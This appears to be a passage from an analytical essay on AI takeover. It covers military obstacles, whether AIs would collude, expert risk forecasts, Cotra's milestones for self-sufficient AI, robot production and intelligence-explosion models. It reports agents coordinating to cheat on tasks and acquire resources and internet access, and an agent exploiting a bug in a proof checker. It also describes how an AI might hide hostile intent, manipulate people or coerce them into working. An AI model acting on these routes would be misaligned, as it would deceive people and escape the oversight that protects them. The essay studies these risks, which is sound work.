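The objection about disease doesn't apply to Afonso, because people around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But he won much less. He held ports that ships could supply and defend, did not rule the great states inland, and failed to take Aden. An equivalent success for an AI might be control of a few vital industries, which would give it a great deal of power but would not be a takeover.

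The role of local allies seems to me the wrong reason to dismiss these cases.

An AI could recruit allies too, and Lanchester's formula shows how much difference they make. A better objection is that the Aztecs and Incas had never met anything like the Spanish and had little time to learn, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades and governments can talk to one another within minutes. These advantages would shrink if the AI did something nobody had thought of, or if people disagreed about whether an attack was under way.

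### Taking on a modern military

Jake Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, thinks many takeover stories pass too quickly over the armed forces. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he quotes Ajeya Cotra's account of how a takeover might happen, in which rogue agents gain control of an AI company and the systems it develops next. Governments and militaries may by then depend entirely on those systems, which would let the agents seize "hard power". Steckler sees three ways AI could do that: take over the weapons a military already has, build its own, or convince the military not to fight.

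The first would be very difficult today. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate most of its weapons, guard them physically and keep them off the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Most "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots and need people to launch them.

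Militaries also change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the system for commanding nuclear weapons used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019. Steckler therefore expects any handover to AI to take a long time, during which people would learn more about the risks. Any one of these obstacles could be overcome, but a takeover would have to overcome all of them.

That reasoning is sound for any one route. If a route has five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the whole route has about a 3% chance. But three such independent routes would together have about a 9% chance, and the steps may not be independent, since an AI capable of taking over weapons factories would probably be good at deceiving generals too. Steckler's evidence is also strongest for the military as it is now. An army that replaced its pilots and launch crews with software would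 remove some of these obstacles, and the previous section's example of 200 attacking drones suggests that this might happen.

The third route is to have soldiers ordered to stand down. They may obey, in which case their equipment doesn't have to be defeated. But controlling the army is not always enough to control the country. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, explains in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that a military coup may fail because the rest of the government and important businesses refuse to cooperate. Refusal is powerful mainly because a government needs people to do its work. If AI did most of that work, officials who refused to cooperate would be easier to replace.

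An AI might also deter an attack by threatening terrible damage. A system that could make biological weapons capable of killing most people would be on a par with the superpowers, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Shulman. Such a threat might protect the AI's computers, but using it to govern people would be harder. North Korea's nuclear weapons, for example, discourage invasion but don't make other countries obey it. Carrying out the threat would also harm the AI itself if it still needed people to maintain its hardware.

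### Defenders with their own AI

People opposing an AI would have AI too. Grace argues that the right comparison is between an AI agent and people with the latest AI tools. An agent that makes pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. Agents still have some advantages. Every part of an agent's work can take account of the final goal, and an agent doesn't lose time passing questions and answers between a person and a tool. Grace expects the second advantage to matter most in brief, fast tasks, whereas someone making one large financial decision has plenty of time to use a calculator.

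By that reasoning, human defenders should do better in a slow political struggle than in a battle that lasts seconds. People would therefore have reason to slow down a contest that an AI would want to speed up, for example by requiring several officials to confirm an order. People can also choose tools they trust over agents that perform slightly better. Grace thinks employers will be reluctant to use an AI where trust matters, because it is hard to know what the AI wants.

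All of this helps only if the defenders' AIs stay on their side. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI on human feedback, described to AXRP (2021) what could happen if they didn't. Ordinary organisations survive a few disloyal workers, but if machines did nearly all the important thinking, it would be as if there were ten bad employees for every human. People might still get what they wanted, but Christiano's best guess was that the machines would get what they wanted instead. They could do so without winning a battle, because people would already depend on them for most decisions.

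### Whether AIs would side with each other

AI systems trained separately by different companies might keep one another in check, as rival countries sometimes do. People could reward an AI for reporting another's plot, and could also send AIs fake invitations to join a conspiracy. An AI that couldn't tell a real invitation from a test would take a risk by accepting, though current models are already fairly good at noticing tests.

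The chance that at least one AI reports a plot depends greatly on how varied the AIs are. Suppose a plot needs 500 AIs, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is less than 1%. If they are copies of one model and all decide the same way, it is 99%. Real copies would fall in between, since they see different information and can reach different conclusions. A government that relied on one company's model for its weapons, networks and police would therefore lose much of the protection that varied systems could give it.

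AI agents have already cooperated against people's instructions, as in AISI's accidental test. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. These agents had similar training and often the same immediate aim, so they had unusually good reasons to help one another. Their behaviour is weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would unite, especially if they had different goals.

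Even rival AIs might make a deal if both wanted freedom from human control. They could agree to divide whatever they gained, though each would have to trust the other to keep its promise, as human conspirators do. A balance of power among AIs therefore wouldn't necessarily protect people. In Mexico, the Spanish and their local allies had opposed long-term interests, but they cooperated until the Aztec capital fell.

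### Christiano's warning

Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto, held from 9 to 11 November 2026, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He thought many people would probably die during such a takeover or soon afterwards.

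In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three at the current pace. We can't divide one figure by the other to find how likely a superintelligence would be to take over, because only the one-in-three figure assumes that nobody slows down.

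Christiano described the contest as mainly political. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he expects an AI opposing a government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If the government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it. This partly answers Steckler, because two million soldiers are a formidable obstacle only if they receive a clear order and believe it is legitimate.

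Christiano is unusually well placed to judge how fast AI is improving. He sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, though he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists, among his reasons for concern, hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Those results are strong evidence of rapid progress in reasoning, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI could hold a coalition together or persuade a general. The tests of those skills are still too easy to settle the matter. His percentages are an expert's judgement, and nobody can check them against past takeovers.

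Christiano's proposal concerns the strength of the human side more than the AI's ability. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and possibly a year. Otherwise, an adversary could steal the methods and race ahead when the companies wanted to slow down for safety. He acknowledges that few people share this view, but says a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

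## When AI could keep running without people

An AI that had beaten all human opposition would still need electricity, and people keep the power stations running. RAND's study of extinction lists the ability to keep going without human maintenance as one of its four requirements. In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR treats that ability as a separate milestone. She defines AI as self-sufficient if the AI systems and the industry behind them could survive and keep multiplying after every human had died.

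Cotra wanted a milestone that people could picture. Readers can interpret "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently, but it is harder for them to disagree about whether AIs could keep running without people. She still expects a period when people would be doing odd jobs and nobody could tell how much the AIs needed them.

### What the AIs would have to keep going

The AIs would most urgently need electricity. Robots would have to fuel and repair the power stations and fix storm-damaged power lines. In the data centres, they would have to replace failed parts and maintain the buildings and cooling systems. That would keep the existing chips running, but chips wear out, so the AIs would also need chip factories (fabs).

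Chip factories depend on other factories. According to The Machine Behind AI, the most advanced chip-printing machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on Zeiss for optics, and Zeiss relies on Schott for special glass. Two mines in Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply 70–90% of the very pure quartz that chip-making needs. Without people, robots would have to mine the quartz, and other robots would have to build those robots, which also contain chips.

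Globaia's online atlas of this supply chain maps 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. If each of the 109 stages had a 99% chance of working without people, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a one in three chance that all of them worked. The chances aren't independent, since a robot that could mend a pump in a quartz mine could probably mend one in a power station. The AIs might also manage without some stages, for example by using simpler chips.

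Cotra's definition requires growth as well as survival. At first, the AIs could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would have to build more chips, data centres and power stations.

An AI could know how to do all of this and still not be self-sufficient, because someone must first build the robots and put it in charge of them. If people had kept doing power station maintenance themselves, the AIs might not be able to make enough robots before the grid failed. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar test as a definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, his test is whether an AI already loaded into robot bodies could carry on civilisation by itself after all humans vanished. Buterin's test supplies the robots, so it mostly measures ability. Cotra's AIs would have to start with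 the robots and factories already in place, so self-sufficiency is a threshold that depends on more than an AI's tier of capability.

Cotra doesn't expect a long gap between the two. She thinks that AI companies, fabs and their suppliers will race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and that regulation and habit won't delay them by more than a couple of years.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

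An industry could come to need people less and less for years before it could do without them. Cotra later marked out three points along the way by asking what would happen to a sector's output if all the people, or all the AIs, disappeared:

- **Adequacy:** removing the people would no longer stop output completely.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would.
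- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

Suppose a country's brickworks make 1,000 tonnes of bricks a day with people and AIs working together, and would make 300 without the AIs. Output without the people might change as follows.

| Point reached | Tonnes a day without people | Tonnes a day without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 |
| Adequacy | 50 | 300 |
| Parity | 400 | 300 |
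| Supremacy | 1,030 | 300 |

In the first row, removing the people cuts output by 100% and removing the AIs cuts it by 70%. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and AIs make each other more productive. At parity, the brickworks would still lose 60% of their output without people, so nobody would want to dismiss the people, but at supremacy the people hinder production.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy because, without people, tractors would stand still and the harvest would be zero. This is true even though farming relies heavily on machines. Cotra guesses that going back to medieval tools would cut harvests by well over 90%. Chess reached supremacy some time ago, since a human partner no longer improves a program's play but still uses resources such as food.

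Cotra applies the three points to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers the whole supply chain, from mines and power stations to fabs. Adequacy in production is slightly weaker than self-sufficiency. Suppose the AIs run on 20 million chips, each chip lasts five years, and factories normally make 10 million a year. If output fell to 5% of that without people, the AIs could make 500,000 chips a year, enough to keep 2.5 million running. The AI population would shrink by seven-eighths before levelling off, and would then have to grow again to count as self-sufficient.

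Cotra's forecasts, all from early 2026, put these milestones fairly close:

- In January, she thought self-sufficient AI possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.
- Her median dates for parity were early 2030 in AI research and mid-2032 in AI production, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.
- She thought AI research might be adequate within a couple of years, and wouldn't have been shocked to learn that it already was. She expected supremacy in research within about a year of parity.

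In January, Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. By "fully", she meant that a leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by only 25%, a threshold between parity and supremacy. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative, but she still thought 10% was about right for full automation of AI research.

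Redwood Research gives slightly later medians, early 2031 for research and late 2034 for production, though its production milestone also requires AI to be as important as people in winning wars. The gap between two medians tends to overstate the time between the milestones, because the later date accounts for possible long delays at every earlier stage. In the same article, the median date for AI that beats the top human experts is about three and a half years after the median for research parity, but Redwood expects the step to take about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035.

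### Cotra's debate with Timothy B. Lee

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks these dates are far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, he gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never arrives.

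Lee's main reason is that things in the physical world take longer than people expect. Six years earlier, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind the robots has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no breakthrough in hardware. Driverless cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

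**Bodies and hands.** Cotra suspects that humanoid robots aren't useful yet mainly because their software is poor. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and a human hand has many touch sensors to help. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has argued that developers lack the data to train on because no sensors can record what a hand feels. The usual reply is that robots can use other senses, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for weak cameras.

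Lee is at least as worried about repairs. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot might need mending after a few days. If robots have to mend one another,

share of work spent on repairs = hours per repair / hours worked between breakdowns

If each robot works 100 hours between breakdowns and takes 20 hours of another robot's time to repair, repairs use up a fifth of the workforce's working time. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair each other. Durability therefore matters much more in a world without people than in a factory where human mechanics can make repairs.

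**Tacit knowledge.** Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of workers each know things that nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra answered that companies would train AI on that knowledge because it is valuable. She added that AIs might become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her answer about training depends on automation happening while the experts are still there to learn from, as her forecast assumes.

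Collier suggested that a chip factory that ran itself would be very valuable. Lee wasn't sure, because the owner would save some salaries but the machines might not run any faster. Cotra replied that the gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the shortage was of expertise, not manual labor.

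The profit argument is weaker further down the supply chain. Collier pointed out that companies have less reason to automate production of the many obscure parts and materials that a fab depends on. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle this work, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing from the same broad training. Lee expects companies to prefer cheap specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, and to hire a person for the rest. I find this the hardest of his objections to answer, because self-sufficiency requires automating the whole job, and a company can stay profitable indefinitely without automating the last 1%.

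**Routes without robots.** Very capable AI might design tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, and do without factories. Cotra found it hard to put a low upper limit on the chance of this. Lee thought that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but that it might take decades, since we can build aeroplanes but are nowhere near building a bird.

They largely agreed on what to watch over the next two or three years: the quality of robot hands and software, how many robots companies make, what the robots cost and how much maintenance they need. Lee would watch humanoids especially closely, because people could keep that last 1% even if every other kind of robot improved rapidly. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain. She wants somebody to go through it stage by stage and record what people still do, starting with TSMC, since neither she nor Lee knew how automated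 its fabs were. Lee guessed that machines already did most of the routine work there and that people mainly dealt with faults.

### Robots and automated industry in 2026

Humanoid robot production is growing very fast from a tiny base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that pace, they would have built about 21,000 in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a similar figure of more than 22,000. But *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports an industry committee's count of more than 40,000 from China alone, or 97% of the world total. Morgan Stanley had forecast 50,000 from China for the whole year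 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*).

Whichever count is right, it doesn't show how much work the robots do. In April, Denain and Rivière wrote that most humanoids could do little useful work, and that customers bought them mainly for research or publicity. The Chinese committee said in August that the industry had moved beyond small trials to routine use. A day later, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) still described the robots as working on trial production lines.

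Robots have made some progress in electricity supply. At a robot conference in Beijing that August, X-Humanoid showed a humanoid checking high-voltage cabinets for faults. Its robots use an AI model from State Grid, China's main grid company, and can read a work order, find the right cabinet and inspect it on their own. X-Humanoid says they already do this in several provinces. Another exhibitor's wall-climbing robots prepare and inspect a large storage tank in four days, which takes workers with scaffolding 15 days to a month.

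A grid without people would need robots to replace the faulty cabinet as well as inspect it. New construction also depends heavily on people. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* examines whether the United States will have enough skilled tradespeople to build its AI infrastructure through 2030.

If software made robots useful tomorrow, factories would still need time to build them. Denain and Rivière found that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into the force a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, so

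greatest possible output = 3,000,000 / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

That is about thirty times the output of 2025, and it would leave no reducers for anything else. That figure is also for robots with simple hands. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and designs like that could require three or more times as many reducers per robot. But the company Physical Intelligence has made simple grippers do precise work by improving the software, which supports Cotra's view that robots' brains matter more than their bodies.

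Denain and Rivière also estimated that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year three years later, and that 5 to 10 million a year is plausible. Lee had in mind a world with 100 million to a billion robots. At 10 million a year, building 100 million would take ten years, even if none of them broke. Robots that helped build other robots could shorten that considerably, but the estimate doesn't include them.

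### Why control could come before self-sufficiency

An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would probably destroy itself too. AI Impacts argues that this would be a serious risk for an AI with long-term goals, because it has to survive to pursue them. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that has no such goals or doesn't mind being destroyed, as with people who kill others and then themselves. It also doesn't rule out an AI killing everyone by accident.

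The AI wouldn't need its whole supply chain to be working on the first day, as long as it was confident of filling each gap in time. With most other demand for electricity gone, the remaining fuel could power the data centres for much longer. If the AI's spare chips would last five years and its robots could restart a fab in four, it might take the chance. If Lee is right that a restart could take decades even for people, the same plan would be fatal, because the chips would run out first.

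It would also have to acquire its robots while people were watching. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that people would notice an ordinary robot industry and attack it before it was finished. That seems doubtful if, as Cotra expects, people are building the robots themselves because they are profitable. Nobody would have a reason to attack until the AI showed hostile intentions, and it could hide them until the robots were ready.

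An AI wouldn't have to replace people to take control, as long as enough of them kept working. Conquerors have usually relied on the people they conquered to grow food and mend roads. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while they still needed people for important physical work.

An AI might keep people working by persuasion. An essay in Live Science describes an AI of middling ability that lets people think it is serving them while it encourages them to build more power stations, memory and chips. People already build these for profit, so the AI might not have to change much. It could also use force. Lee thinks that a decade or more before AI becomes fully self-sufficient, it could in theory run a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and did exactly as it told them. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

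Whether people could stop an AI by refusing to work depends partly on how many of them it needs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AIs running. A strike or sabotage by a fraction of them could do enormous damage, and an AI would find it hard to watch or bribe them all. She thinks automation could reduce the number to thousands. Lee doubts it, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. But if Cotra is right, a few thousand prisoners or willing helpers would be enough, and no one else could stop the AI by refusing to work.

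Self-sufficiency would remove one reason for an AI to keep people alive, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to kill them. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. The commenter guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and saw a greater danger in an AI making the Earth uninhabitable by expanding its industry as fast as possible. Keeping the planet fit for people might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, so their survival could depend on whether it cared enough about them to wait.

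## Self-improvement, new technology and the limits of superintelligence

An AI that lacked allies, robots or its own chip factories might get them sooner if it first became much more intelligent. In most accounts of how a superhuman system could become godlike, AI first takes over improving AI and does it far faster than people can, and the resulting system then invents technology that nobody can resist. Either stage could stall, and physics and mathematics limit what any mind could do, however intelligent.

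### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could keep scaling up computing power, models and data, though nobody knows how much each increase would improve AI's abilities. They could find a new paradigm to replace today's method of training large neural networks, though such a shift is almost impossible to forecast. Many human-level agents could form a collective that outperforms any organisation of people. Or AI could do the research that produces better AI, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Progress on one route would speed up the others.

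Genewein and colleagues compare three kinds of recursive self-improvement to how humans became more capable. An AI can rewrite the code and designs of its successors, as evolution changed our genes. It can also produce proofs, tools and worked solutions for later models to learn from, as human culture does. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in this second way, keeping the same design but searching for better moves than its first guesses and training on them. Finally, groups of AIs can specialise, as people do, which frees resources for still more specialists. People have relied mostly on culture and specialisation because genes change slowly, but developers can redesign an AI within months.

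Seven frictions could slow or stop this progress.

| Friction | How it could slow AI | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good material to train on | Simulations and data that AI generates |
| Resources | Chips, energy and money can't keep growing as fast | Income from AI and more efficient software |
| Limits of neural networks | The current method stops short of AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
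| Harder research | Each discovery takes more effort than the last | Far more AI researchers |
| Abstraction | AI recombines human concepts but can't form new ones | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can score superhuman work quickly and reliably | AI that helps to write and mark tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or a public backlash lead to limits | Competition between companies and countries |

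Research can get harder as a field advances. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips from other work. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the budget for the original number of AI researchers would cover all of them after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the increasing difficulty of research may slow progress only slightly, although the AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

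Evaluation may be a bigger problem for self-improvement, because an AI that trains on its own work needs a way to tell good work from bad. In one study that Genewein and colleagues cite, a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, though some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. A self-improving system with a flawed checker could get better at fooling the checker instead of doing better work.

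### A model of runaway improvement

A single equation can show why people expect such different results from self-improvement. Let A be an AI's ability at AI research, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^p

The left side is the speed at which A improves, k sets the overall pace, and p determines how strongly current ability speeds up further improvement. If p is between 0 and 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is 1, the percentage rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

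When p = 2, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

where A₀ is the starting ability. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero when t = 1/(kA₀). If A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, that happens after two years.

| Years | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 2.07 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 2.16 | 2.55 | 16 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

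In the last column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The three columns barely differ in the first few months, so it would be hard to tell from early data which curve we were on.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) treats the infinite value as a sign that the equation must stop applying before then. The paper's likely explanation is that each trip round the loop takes time, because a new model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help build the next one. In the table's last column, the tenth doubling would have to take about 17 hours. If a new generation never took less than a month and each one doubled A, growth would settle at twelve doublings a year. A would still increase 4,096-fold a year, but this growth is exponential, so A would not reach infinity at any finite time.

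Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at all times. Models that allow only powers of A leave out this possibility, so they make a singularity look more likely than it is.

The exponent p comes from two opposing effects in a standard economic model of research. Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the output, because they duplicate one another's work. A number called λ measures how much the extra researchers add. Ideas also get harder to find, and a number called β measures how quickly. If AI does all the research and A is the efficiency of its software, then

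p = 1 + λ − β

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1 and growth explodes, but raising β to 1 lowers p to 0.6 and growth slows down. The dispute can therefore depend on a modest difference in how quickly good ideas run out. Ord points out that this version describes an explosion in efficiency. It would give us many more AI researchers for the same computing power, but they wouldn't necessarily be cleverer.

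### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the case for such explosions rests on implausible assumptions about growth. The hypothesis requires AI to keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is far beyond people. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, which he argues its best-known defenders, including Chalmers and Bostrom, don't supply.

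Thorstad's reasons for doubt include the rising difficulty of finding ideas and the physical limits on computing hardware. He also argues that any part of the process that can't speed up will hold back the rest, as experiments that must be done in sequence would hold back a very large AI workforce.

He also objects that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while performance on many tasks, such as chess, has risen roughly linearly. If each fixed gain in intelligence needs ten times as much computing as the last, even exponential growth in resources produces only steady progress. The objection is weaker against an AI that finds better methods as well as using more hardware, since a new method can change how much each unit of computing improves performance. But a thousandfold gain in efficiency still need not make an AI a thousand times more intelligent in any useful sense.

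### Estimates of the real feedback

Researchers have tried to measure whether the feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues of the returns to software research, measured by a ratio, λ/β, that has to be above 1 for an explosion. It concluded that the returns might be high enough, but that the evidence was inconclusive and developers should prepare for the possibility.

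Even with high returns, research could run short of chips for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. They can in the paper's baseline model, but not in a second model, which assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading AI models. In that case, self-improvement fizzles out. The answer therefore depends on whether discoveries made in small experiments still work at full size.

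In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set a threshold that companies could check. It is based on how much AI research productivity increases with each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. By their rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more computing or staff if each point added at least 15%. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would multiply productivity by about 2.4, less than the required 4. But the 9% figure has been rising, so it could pass the threshold soon.

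They also warn that AI might improve quickly only at the narrow task of making AI more efficient. The computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years. Such gains help anyone building a better language model, but they could continue without AI becoming much better at running a factory or winning a war.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also distinguishes the returns to making AI cheaper from the returns to making it more capable. Its condition for an explosion is again that a measure of the returns exceeds 1. If that measure were 0.8, each extra 1% of accumulated research would lower the growth rate by 0.2%, so an initial burst of progress would gradually fade.

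### The acceleration at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in the computing power used for training didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

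The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

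A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how quickly researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, so their pace must have risen perhaps two or three times. Finding them requires both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments hasn't changed,

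speed of algorithmic progress = √(speed of labour)

Labour must therefore have sped up by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). Cotra's rough estimate is ten, because researchers are also using up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside the company, which is more useful than having nine extra colleagues who have to coordinate.

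Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace is compatible with either side of the dispute. If AI takes over more of the research each month, progress can speed up for a while even when p is below 1, then slow down once little is left to take over. We could conclude that the feedback was sustaining itself only if the speed-up continued after that point without a matching increase in chips. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold and METR's result therefore don't contradict each other.

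### Forecasts of the pace

Patel (2026) argues for a fast transition in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to at least match the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

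Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord has objected that AI still shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better. Much of the progress comes from persistence and combining existing ideas. An AI researcher told Patel, for example, that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

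The comparison is fairly convincing for improvements that a quick test can measure, but less so for choosing what to measure, which one critic called most of the work of building AGI. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel suggests tests such as how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and argues that a better learning algorithm usually helps with many tasks at once. Patel and a student also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Most of the gains from data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers already do without being experts in the subject matter, so the result doesn't necessarily favour people with specialist knowledge.

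Two weeks later, Patel hosted a debate between Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, whereas Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

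They mainly disagreed about what AI researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks they would probably accelerate progress a great deal, and that weaknesses such as slow learning would then disappear quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback would last through many orders of magnitude. They agreed that even a 20% chance called for a serious plan. Recent forecasts have tended to be too slow. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic.

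### Molecular machines

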